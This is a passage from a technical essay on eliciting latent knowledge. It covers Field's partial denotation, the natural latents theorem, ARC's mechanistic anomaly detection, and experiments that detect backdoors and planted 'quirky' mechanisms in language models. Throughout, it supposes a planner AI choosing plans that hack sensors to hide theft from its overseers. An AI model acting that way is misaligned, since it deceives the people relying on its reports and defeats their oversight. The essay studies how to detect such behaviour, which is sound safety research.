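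This partly settles how much calculation a translation may do. It also helps with a problem Demski raises. He imagines a probability distribution over both the predictor's computation and events that people can describe, so that one could ask how probable a theft is given what the predictor has computed. If this distribution reasoned without limit, it would reveal consequences that the predictor had never worked out, and Demski doesn't know how to restrict it to the predictor's own level of reasoning. Counting the computation that the translation adds would at least show how far it had gone beyond that level.

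The test has to cover many nights, because a reporter that always answers "no" might be right on a single night without doing any work. Aaronson shows that the choice of questions then matters. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to a hard set of questions if the set covers large numbers in general, but to a very easy one if it covers only numbers ending in 0. Whether somebody knows the answer depends on whether they notice the final digit. Similarly, a predictor might save a reporter a lot of work on nights of crude theft but none on nights of clever theft.

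We usually can't prove that every method that works without the predictor takes at least as much computation, and Aaronson's own claim about chess is only a conjecture. The amount of work saved also varies, and if the predictor halves the reporter's work, it would remain unclear whether the knowledge is in the predictor. The test also excludes only translations whose content doesn't come from the predictor. Reading out the predictor's record of a guard's beliefs may take little computation and depend entirely on the predictor. The reporter would then be using real knowledge from the predictor to answer the wrong question.

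### Words that fit more than one thing

Perhaps enough requirements would leave exactly one translation. *Can ELK be brute forced* proposes writing down the human model of physics and using unlimited computing power to prove that the predictor's model reduces to it under normal conditions, much as physicists show that general relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics. The proof would supply the translation. The post says this could be difficult if the predictor mixes high-level and low-level variables, uses several models of physics at once, or relies on rules of thumb instead of laws. But it argues that there should be one canonical way to match two theories, because if several were equally good, human physics wouldn't be grounded in anything.

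Newton's own word "mass" shows that this conclusion is too strong. Newtonian physicists believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass is the same for every observer. In the theory of relativity, no single quantity satisfies both. Rest mass m₀ is the same for everyone, but momentum is velocity times the relativistic mass,

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light. For a body with a rest mass of one kilogram that moves at the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two masses differ by about five millionths of a gram. At 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms. A proof that covered only normal conditions would hardly distinguish them.

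In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" *partially denoted* both relativistic mass and rest mass, because nothing made it refer to one rather than the other. On his account, a sentence is true if it is true on both readings of "mass", false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "If two bodies go from one speed to another in the same time, the one with more mass needs more force" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false, since it holds only for relativistic mass. "Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for every observer" is false, because neither quantity satisfies both halves. Claims in Newtonian physics could therefore still be true or false, even though "mass" fitted two quantities.

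The philosopher Philip Kitcher found a different pattern in the chemistry of Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned brightly and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the term refers to nothing when it is used to mean air that has lost its phlogiston. But Priestley also breathed the gas and reported that his chest felt light afterwards. Kitcher argued that in this report the same term referred to oxygen, so the report could be true. What the term referred to depended on what had led Priestley to use it, which also helps explain how people who believe in miasma can be right about an outbreak.

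One of a predictor's representations might fit "diamond" and "hard, clear stone" equally well, as "mass" fits two quantities. Another might track the stone itself when the predictor forecasts what a jeweller will find, but only the stone's appearance when it forecasts footage. No fixed translation of the second representation would then be right, though one that varied with context might be.

Field's rule suggests that differences between translations do no harm when every acceptable translation gives the same answer, since the predictor then clearly has that answer. But the rule is useful only after other requirements have removed the bad translations. If the scrambled interpretations remained, hardly any answer would be clear. Even if the only bad translation left were the indirect map, which translates through the footage, its answer would differ from the intended map's for every undetectable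 hack.

### Three readings of "the diamond is still here"

The same rule applies to human words, which can also have several readings. For example, "the diamond is still here" could mean that the same object is here with an unbroken history, that the same atoms are here, or that a crystal of the same kind is here.

| What happened | Same object, unbroken history | Same atoms | Same kind of crystal | Is the answer clear? |
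|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clearly yes |
| A thief swapped it for glass | No | No | No | Clearly no |
| Someone replaced its atoms one by one | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Someone took it apart into atoms and rebuilt it | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| A thief swapped it for another real diamond | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

Replacing the diamond with glass is theft under every reading. Replacing it with another diamond is unclear only while the third reading remains available. An owner who asks about *her* diamond has ruled out that reading, so the answer is "no". A factory that uses diamonds to cut steel would keep only the third reading, so the answer would be "yes".

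The other two unclear events are harder because people care about both continuity and material and haven't decided which matters more. Even the entries in the table are open to some dispute. For example, most people think a watch survives when a jeweller takes it apart and reassembles it, so they might say the same of the rebuilt diamond.

Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters in different ways and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering, a precaution that resembles Field's rule. They warn that this stops working if developers select reporters for alarming answers or simply for being different. With enough arbitrary reporters, at least one would report tampering for any plan, just as enough arbitrary interpretations would make every answer unclear.

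The owner can also ask whether the diamond is still here in all three senses at once. That question has a definite answer for all five events, which is "yes" if nobody touched the diamond and "no" otherwise. This works for the same reason that the two claims about mass were false when combined. However, someone has to think of the three senses beforehand, and the answer is also "no" after a harmless repair that replaced a few of the stone's atoms.

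## When translation is guaranteed: the natural latents theorem

The raters' answers fit so many translations because they put few limits on what a word may refer to. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell ask which concepts people could choose so that any good predictor of the same events would have to determine them, whatever concepts it used itself.

The work grew out of what Wentworth called the *pointers problem*. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of two worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The pictures look much the same, so people rank the two worlds about equally, although they would prefer the one without the genocide. They care about something they would have to infer, because the pictures don't show it. *The Pointers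 Problem Distilled* explains that an AI that relies only on such rankings serves people's estimates of what they value, so it ignores suffering that nobody can see. To do better, the AI would have to connect what people care about to something in its own model, which ontology mismatch could make difficult.

### Two conditions on a hidden variable

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains them with its own *latent variable*, a quantity that neither observes directly. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice treats some numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a big neural network. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

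Two conditions matter. A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

It then accounts for everything that either observation reveals about the other. A latent satisfies *redundancy* if each observation determines it alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If someone leaves out either observation, Alice can still recover the latent from the one that remains.

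A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates this with a mixture of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Height and colour are correlated across the whole mixture but not within either species, so the species mediates between them. The species is also redundant, because either height or colour alone identifies it.

The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of whichever latent Bob uses if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

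### Why the conditions are enough, and why Alice needs them

Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, so that it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Independent quantities can be equal with certainty only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell use the fact that Bob may choose any latent that mediates. X₁ itself mediates, since anyone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ if Bob chooses X₁, and of X₂ if he chooses X₂, so a guarantee that covers every possible Bob requires redundancy. As a reader pointed out in the discussion of *Natural Latents*, Alice could satisfy redundancy with a constant, such as 7. But her latent must also mediate, which rules out a constant whenever X₁ and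 X₂ are related.

These conditions are the most general only because we assume nothing else about Bob. If we knew more about how he builds his models, weaker conditions might be enough.

Real instruments make errors, so the theorem also needs an approximate version. Let H(A | X) be the average uncertainty about A that remains after someone learns X, measured in bits. It is zero if X settles the matter and one bit if X leaves two equally likely possibilities. Let I(X₁; X₂ | B) be the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ when B is known, which is zero under exact mediation. If A is Alice's latent and B is Bob's, then

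H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂).

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short proof along these lines:

1. Once B is known, split the remaining uncertainty about A into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would leave.
2. The part that it would leave is at most H(A | X₁).
3. X₂ nearly determines A. So what X₁ reveals about A is at most what it reveals about X₂, which is I(X₁; X₂ | B), plus the uncertainty H(A | X₂).

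If the mediation error is at most ε and each redundancy error is at most δ, Bob's latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

### A coin in two batches

Suppose Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. Each batch gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016.

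The bias mediates exactly, because anyone who knows it learns nothing about one batch from the other. But it isn't exactly redundant, because neither batch reveals the precise bias. One might have 620 heads and the other 605. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* shows that longer batches don't remove this problem. A second batch of the same length halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the bias, however long the batches are.

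Alice therefore needs a coarser concept. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, it is whether the first batch contains more heads or more tails. The first batch settles this completely, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits, since the batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is close to 0.5. If Bob's latent is the exact bias, the bound is

0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits.

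Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives a bound of about 0.12. The bound would be the same for any other latent that mediated exactly between the batches, even one from a neural network with no variable for bias.

A finer concept would tell Alice more, but the batches would agree on it less often. If she rounded the first batch's share of heads to the nearest tenth, the batches could disagree near ten boundaries instead of one. By a rough calculation, the second batch would leave nearly half a bit of uncertainty about the rounded share.

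### Noise and a failed proof

Exact natural latents hardly ever occur in practice. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* takes a random bit and a copy of it, then replaces the copy with an unrelated random bit 1% of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of values is now possible, so only constants can be determined with certainty from either bit alone. For two noisy camera feeds of the same room, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how closely a latent can meet both conditions at once, and concludes that an AI's version of a shared concept will always differ somewhat from ours unless both have exactly the same view. A yes-or-no question such as whether the diamond is there can still come close to exact redundancy if the instruments are reliable.

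Researchers have also used a looser definition of redundancy, which requires only that either observation adds almost nothing about the latent once the other is known. A reader commenting on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a temperature that affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. After looking at the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but we still don't know what the temperature is. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that whenever a natural latent exists under this looser definition, there is also one that each observation nearly determines. In this example, that latent would be whether the temperature is in the range at which the mirror fogs.

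Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in the proof. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they report that the claim still seemed true. In their numerical searches, the best definite latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best loose one. In August 2026, Lorell published a computer-checked proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, with a factor of 1,771. Later work reduced this to 96 and showed that the factor can't be lower than 1.948. The translation theorem uses the strict definition, so the flaw never affected it, but the flaw had left unclear how many useful concepts that definition might exclude.

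### Two sensors in the vault

Suppose the SmartVault has a scale under the pedestal and a camera. On ordinary nights, each shows whether the diamond is there. Once we know whether the diamond is there, their remaining errors are unrelated, since a smudge on the lens doesn't affect the scale. The diamond's presence is then close to a natural latent.

Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be there or not, and each sensor is wrong 1% of the time. Each reading leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. Any latent that mediates exactly between the sensors therefore leaves at most 0.16 bits, compared with one bit before anyone looks. This bound applies even to a predictor that tracks only atoms, provided it gives the readings the same probabilities as people do and its variables account for the agreement between the sensors. Those variables are therefore guaranteed to distinguish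 nearly always whether the diamond is there, even if none of them is a variable for diamonds.

Additional sensors can protect this guarantee from limited tampering. The proof in *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* works for two groups of observations as well as for two single ones. If the owner divides six reliable sensors into two groups of three, a thief who hacks one sensor can't change the majority in either group, so each group still shows whether the diamond is there.

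### A hack that reaches every sensor

Now suppose a thief can hack both the camera and the scale, and that the sensors are otherwise perfect. The probabilities are invented.

| What happens | Probability | Camera | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | 0.900 | Diamond | Diamond |
| A thief takes it openly | 0.099 | No diamond | No diamond |
| A thief takes it and hacks both sensors | 0.001 | Diamond | Diamond |

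Each sensor perfectly determines whether the diamond *appears* to be there, and this appearance also mediates between the sensors, which makes it an exact natural latent. Any two exact natural latents for the same observations determine each other, so it is the only one, apart from relabelling. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation into the human simulator's concept, not the owner's.

Each sensor leaves an average of about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the real diamond, so the bound is about 0.023 bits. The bound is small, but it is an average over all nights, and hacks are rare. Bob could therefore use the appearance of a diamond as his latent, meet every condition and stay within the bound, even though his latent would have the same value on a hacked night as on a quiet one.

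The planner makes this worse because it selects plans for their reassuring readings. Suppose half the plans it selects from this way involve a hack. Among all the plans with reassuring readings, a sensor then gives no information about the diamond, so each sensor leaves a full bit of uncertainty. The bound is two bits, but there is only one bit to know, so the theorem guarantees nothing about undetectable theft, the case ELK most needs to cover. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* makes the related point that a latent is natural only relative to a set of data. If someone painted every tulip blue, the model of the flowers would have to change.

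A translation can exist even when none is guaranteed. A guarantee has to cover every Bob whose latent mediates, but ELK concerns one particular predictor. Suppose the hack causes a faint flicker in the footage. One Bob could treat the flicker as noise that belongs to the camera alone and leave it out of his latent, so the guarantee fails. But a predictor that uses the hack to forecast the flicker still distinguishes a hacked night from a quiet one.

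People could also restore redundancy by considering things outside the vault. A stolen diamond adds weight to a thief's bag and may later appear in a dealer's records. If each of these reliably reveals the theft, and people and the predictor agree on their probabilities, the theorem applies again. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader noted that people could then estimate what they care about from the AI's latent without observing such things themselves. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. The SmartVault's predictor also learns only to forecast footage, so it may never model the bag or the dealer.

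### Slightly different predictions

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observations. That is awkward for ELK, where the predictor is useful because it predicts better than people do.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how much can depend on this assumption, using the example of a cable that carries a million random bits. If the cable works, the output copies the input, and the natural latent is the whole message. If it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, and there is nothing for a latent to explain. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to the cable being broken, while Bob gives that probability to the cable working. Only about 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's view into the other's, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

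People and the SmartVault's predictor could disagree in a similar way if people thought a perfect hack was almost impossible and the predictor had seen signs of one. The observations that reveal a hack to the predictor can therefore also undermine the agreement the theorem requires.

One commenter questioned whether this is a defect, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject, and also doubted that agents with slightly different training data would differ in the way Alice and Bob do. As a partial repair, the post constructs each agent's latent by *resampling*, which means redrawing each observation from its distribution given the others. In the cable example, the new latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observations. The post also proves a general bound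 for latents of this kind, though it gets weaker as the number of observations grows.

### Whether anyone can find the translation, and whether the predictor has computed it

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a suitable function exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. When asked about uses in AI safety, one of them said that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably very deeply confused, and that the two were focusing on a broader theory of agency first.

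Adragna objects that any set of data contains a huge number of natural latents. "Dog" captures what all the dogs in a collection share, but the grey dogs with three legs share something more, and every other subset may too. A collection of 20 dogs has more than a million subsets, and it isn't clear which of their latents an AI would learn. One possible answer is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others.

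*Condensation*, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, organises these concepts by giving each group of observations its own variable. It could place "grey dogs with three legs" below "dogs" instead of treating the two as alternatives. According to *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of a more general result. If two models score perfectly under the theory, each concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. People would still have to find the variables inside a trained network and label them.

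Resampling can construct a natural latent but doesn't label it. If Carol redraws one batch of flips from its probability distribution given the other batch, the new batch keeps roughly the same bias but loses the original order of heads and tails. Because the result is just another list of 1,000 flips, someone still has to recognise that the bias is what matters.

The theorem also can't show that the predictor has worked out the answer. Its proof allows Bob's latent to be X₁ itself, which could be a raw camera recording or an uncounted list of flips. Whether heads are in the majority is a function of that list, but if Bob only stores the list, he hasn't counted the heads. The theorem doesn't limit how long the function is or how long it takes to run, so it can't settle whether a predictor that tracks atoms already knows where the diamond is.

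## Asking why the camera shows a diamond

If a thief can hack every sensor, the theorem about natural latents guarantees a translation only for the question of whether the diamond *appears* to be there. In late 2022, ARC described an approach that avoids translation, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. The method is to find out why the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond, and check whether the reason is the same as on nights that people trust. Christiano and colleagues had named an early version their most promising candidate in 2021, and over the following year they came to focus almost entirely on it.

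### The usual reason for the picture

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano's account of joint work with Mark Xu, starts from how specific the predictor's forecasts are. An image of a diamond is a particular pattern of millions of pixels. Cameras at different angles show the same diamond, and it hardly changes from one moment to the next. A network wouldn't produce this pattern by accident, so there should be an explanation of how its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce it.

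One explanation for the predicted image is that training rewarded accurate forecasts and diamonds really do look like that. Christiano sets this aside because it leaves out what happens inside the network, and he wants an explanation that starts from the finished weights and the inputs. If the predictor represents lasting objects, the explanation might be that a diamond is an object and objects keep their properties. If it tracks atoms, the explanation might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so every frame receives much the same light. The explanation can use the predictor's own concepts, without anyone having to match them with ours.

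The method has four steps:

1. Collect nights on which the camera shows a diamond and people are confident that nobody tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on those nights.
3. On a new night with the same forecast, check whether π still accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. According to π, the picture stays the same because the atoms stayed where they were. But the robber removed those atoms, and the picture is unchanged only because the fake looks like the diamond. If the robber hacks the camera instead, π fails because the camera no longer records light from the pedestal. π fails even if the fake matches the diamond down to the position of each atom. Normally an arrangement of atoms lasts because small disturbances can't dislodge it,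 but here it went through an enormous disturbance designed to leave no trace.

These verdicts agree with ARC's earlier rule that a reporter must reject the ordinary causal story whenever it is false, but the check now uses the predictor's own terms. The check also differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A night can look strange when only the usual mechanism is involved, and it can look entirely normal when something else is involved too.

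This changes which cases are clear. If a predictor tracks atoms and has never calculated where the diamond is, people can disagree about whether it knows that the diamond is gone, but they can still see that its forecast no longer depends on a stable arrangement of atoms. The method can give a result even for the coarse predictor that sorts nights into types, which can't distinguish a raid that found the diamond from one that didn't. That predictor produces its forecast for a raid differently from its forecast for a quiet night, so the method could flag both kinds of raid. A flag would make it clear that the usual mechanism hadn't produced the forecast, but it wouldn't reveal whether the diamond was gone.

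### How finely to divide an explanation

In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. Its researchers were developing *heuristic arguments* as an alternative to proof. These estimate the result of a calculation by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection between them. ARC didn't expect anyone to prove from a network's weights that diamonds usually stay put.

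A realistic explanation would also contain many reasons, some of them bad. Suppose the predictor's reassuring forecasts for trusted nights arise in three ways (the figures are invented):

| Why the camera shows a diamond | Share of reassuring forecasts |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 98.99% |
| A guard stops a thief | 1% |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | 0.01% |

Tampering can have a small share even if it never happened on a trusted night, because the predictor may still give it some probability. In practice the list would be in the predictor's terms, so people wouldn't know which reasons were bad. But if they had chosen the trusted nights carefully, they could be confident that bad reasons made up less than a small share ε, such as 0.1%.

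The method then considers every selection of reasons that accounts for at least 99.9% of the forecasts, and flags the plan if any such selection fails to account for tonight's forecast. A selection without tampering still accounts for 99.99%, so the method flags a night of tampering. A selection without the guard accounts for only 99%, so every acceptable selection includes him, and the method doesn't flag a night when he stops a thief. If people had set ε at 2%, the method would have flagged that night too.

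The result also depends on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. Suppose the explanation splits the quiet nights into 1,000 equally common kinds. Each kind has a share of just under 0.1%, so a selection can leave out any one of them, and the method flags every quiet night. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable. People could choose a smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans that keep the diamond safe for roughly the usual mixture of reasons.

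A worse version of the problem would make the method useless. Every new night has some property X that is rare among the trusted nights, such as a particular pattern of dust on the lens. We could split each reason into "this happens and X is true" and "this happens and X is false" and keep only the second part. The parts we kept would account for nearly all the trusted nights but not the new one. ARC hoped to prevent this by finding one explanation and selecting only from the parts that explanation already has, so an explanation that doesn't involve dust would have no separate part for dusty nights.

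Dividing the explanation too coarsely has the opposite effect. If the explanation is only that light from a diamond-shaped object reaches the lens, it also applies to a good fake. People don't need to share the predictor's concepts to use this method, but its results depend on how the explanation is divided, and people may have no independent way to judge the division.

### Gliders without a definition

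ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (December 2022) works through a case simple enough to follow from start to finish. It uses the same grid of cells as ARC's earlier example, but people see only two cells, through sensors A and B. The sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and a glider takes 100 steps to travel from one to the other.

Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. This happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. People guess that something travels from A to B and call it a "glider", without knowing what it looks like. They train a model to generate realistic sensor readings, which it does by filling a grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, applying the rules for 1,000 steps and reading off the two cells.

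An explanation of the pattern can start from a crude estimate and improve it:

1. Treat all cells as independent. The estimated chance that a cell is alive falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. This predicts no connection between A and B.
2. Add that the random starting grid sometimes contains the five live cells of a glider, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell.
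3. Estimate that the cells in the glider's path will probably be empty.
4. Apply the rules to these cells, which shows that the glider sets off A and, 100 steps later, B.

The improved estimate is about 0.004%, less than half the true rate but 40 times the estimate for independent sensors. It rests on two claims, that the five cells appear and that nothing interferes with them. When the pattern occurs again, a program can check whether both claims hold this time. If they do, the program counts the cause as a glider, even though nobody has defined "glider" for it.

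A fuller explanation would include other reasons the sensors might fire 100 steps apart, such as coincidence or an acorn, a small pattern that spreads over a wide area. Coincidences don't contribute to the correlation between the sensors, so people can exclude them by asking for an explanation of the correlation. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the rest. If people require an explanation to cover only 99.9%, it can leave out acorns, so the method flags every acorn as possibly not a glider.

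ARC speculates about how the finished method would classify some harder cases:

| What happens | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| One glider sets off A and another sets off B | Not a glider |
| A glider hits debris after A, and the collision makes a new glider that reaches B | Not a glider |
| A glider starts to fall apart after hitting debris, then a second piece of debris restores it | Probably not a glider |
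| An unusual mechanism, such as a glider gun, makes the glider | ARC hopes it counts as a glider |
| Machinery clears debris out of the glider's way | ARC hopes it counts as a glider |

The damaged glider would be a borderline case for anyone who relied on the everyday concept. Here the answer depends on how common such accidents are in the training data and on the threshold people have chosen. That makes it definite, but slightly different data could change it.

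The post then applies the method to a strawberry on a plate. People have noticed that a certain shape, colour, flavour and pattern of seeds go together, and the method tests whether they go together in this strawberry for the normal reason. A strawberry that a robot picked from a field should pass. An imitation from a laboratory fails, and so does an atom-by-atom copy, whose properties go together only because a machine copied them. Even a berry from a living plant fails if somebody sequenced a strawberry's genome and built the plant's genome to match.

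Christiano at first thought that rejecting the atomic copy was a mistake, but he came to think it was exactly right, because he wouldn't want an AI asked to move him somewhere to kill him and leave a perfect copy at the destination. But many people would call the berry from the living plant a strawberry. The human concept probably still applies there, even though the usual mechanism is clearly absent.

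### New mechanisms that do no harm

The glider gun is a harder case. Each glider it emits sets off A and then B, and most people would say that gliders caused these patterns. But the explanation in the example includes the claim that gliders come from the random starting grid, so the method flags the gun's gliders as anomalies. People could add guns to the trusted examples, but guns might occur only in worlds with complex AI systems, and those systems could also tamper with the sensors and fool whoever labels the examples.

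The same thing could happen in the vault. If nobody tried to steal the diamond on any trusted night, the usual reason for its safety is that nobody tried. An AI that stops a robber with a clever new defence keeps the diamond safe for a different reason, and the method may flag its plan just as it would flag a hacked camera. Christiano considers this much more serious than false alarms from a badly chosen ε. The diamond is plainly still on its pedestal, so this is a clear case that the new method could get wrong. Even so, a system limited to familiar mechanisms could do some things better than people can.

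He proposes using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and having people look for the *latest common cause* of their readings instead of everything that led up to it. That cause is the diamond being safe both on a quiet night and on a night with a clever defence, but not when a thief tampers with both sensors.

To find it, the method would consider only explanations that account for nearly all the agreement between the sensors on trusted nights and also account for each of tonight's readings separately. It would then check whether any of these explanations fails to account for tonight's *agreement*.

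If a clever defence protected the diamond, an explanation of tonight's readings has to include that the defence keeps the diamond safe, and an explanation of the trusted nights has to include that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree. Together, these claims also explain why the sensors agree tonight. If a thief tampered with the sensors, an explanation can include that the thief altered the camera and that the thief altered the plate, but leave out that tampering makes the camera and plate agree, because the trusted nights hardly depend on that claim. The method would therefore flag only the tampering.

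ARC was unsure whether this would work, because a correlation normally describes many cases and it isn't obvious what it means to explain one on a single night. ARC thought such an explanation made sense for one simple kind of heuristic argument, but it mostly set the proposal aside until it had a better account of explanations.

### Prime numbers and their imitators

Even when two mechanisms are clearly different, there may be no practical way to tell which one is at work. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number n is prime:

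1. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n.
2. Divide aⁿ by n and take the remainder.
3. If the remainder is a, n passes.

With a = 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. 15 fails because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. Prime numbers always pass, and nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of a. The exceptions are the *Carmichael numbers*, which aren't prime but pass for every a.

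The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number n that is a product of different primes passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime number meets this condition automatically because its only prime factor is itself, whereas 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 happen to divide 560.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to the camera showing a diamond, a prime number to a diamond on its pedestal, and a Carmichael number to a hacked camera. Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing random numbers might never find one. But suppose this person asks an AI for a number that passes the test and has some property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers. The AI may well return a Carmichael number, just as the SmartVault's planner may choose a plan that hacks the camera.

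Better tests exist. One of them uses the fact that if n is prime, only 1 and n − 1 leave a remainder of 1 when somebody squares them and divides by n (among the numbers from 1 to n − 1). A computer can find the remainder of 2⁵⁶⁰ by starting from 2³⁵ and squaring four times. For n = 561, the remainders are

263, 166, 67, 1, 1.

Squaring 67 and dividing by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. The calculation already contained this evidence, but someone had to know which fact about primes to look for. Christiano points out that there is no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one of the better tests, and that people lacked such tests until the 1970s. Similarly, a predictor might have learned to forecast hacked cameras without giving anyone an efficient way to recognise them.

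He knew of no example in which two clearly different mechanisms could not be distinguished efficiently. Still, he guessed there was only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If it were false, ELK would fail in other ways too. Training can't produce an honest reporter if no efficient calculation separates a safe diamond from a hacked camera, and people inspecting the network would face the same obstacle. In some sense the predictor wouldn't know whether the diamond was safe, so one could argue that its reporter hadn't failed a clear case. Christiano resists this conclusion as long as "knowledge" remains vague, because the planner could still choose plans that end in disaster. He would rather find another solution, such as sensors that an AI could defeat only by deliberately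 trying, assuming people could detect the attempt.

### Experiments with planted mechanisms

Researchers can test anomaly detectors by planting a second mechanism in a network. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four names from the first group. The test was whether they could then detect the models using the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

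The score was the probability that a detector rated a random anomalous example more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama, even though it could also use the unlabelled test questions. On Llama, many scores for non-arithmetic subjects were close to chance. No detector worked well for every model and subject.

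The faulty rule often gives the correct answer. The questions where it does are the closest match to the vault, where a real diamond and a hacked camera produce the same picture. On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.926 on these questions and 0.964 on those where the rule gave a wrong answer. On Llama, the scores were 0.806 and 0.766. The detector's success therefore didn't depend on the answer being unusual.

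The result may have depended partly on the names. An earlier version of the test used only Alice and Bob, and on several subjects one of the detectors did much better on it than on the version with more names. Johnston and colleagues suspected that this detector had been responding to the name. An unfamiliar name is a real difference from the trusted examples, but it isn't the difference the detector is meant to find.

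Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got better results with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a test because it is easy to create them and to check whether a detector works. The method of Keenan and colleagues makes many small changes to the network's weights and records how each change affects its loss on trusted examples and on the new input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. In the simplest version, the score for a new input x is the average over trusted examples z of

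corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)),

where w stands for the changed weights, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the answer the unchanged network gives to x. A low score indicates an anomaly.

Across seven kinds of backdoor and four sets of images, the method averaged a defence rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. In language models it distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones with a score of at least 0.98, on the same scale as the detectors for Alice and Bob. It worked even on models whose activations had been disguised to defeat other detectors.

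Keenan and colleagues argue that the method succeeds because a backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so it tends to rely on weights that hardly affect the trusted examples. It's unclear whether sensor tampering would also rely on such weights in a predictor. A predictor that tracks atoms would use the same physics for a quiet night and for a hack, so small changes to its weights might affect both forecasts in the same way. In preliminary tests, the method also detected unfamiliar kinds of images. That is useful for finding faults, but an unfamiliar image may be harmless, just as a clever defence may be.

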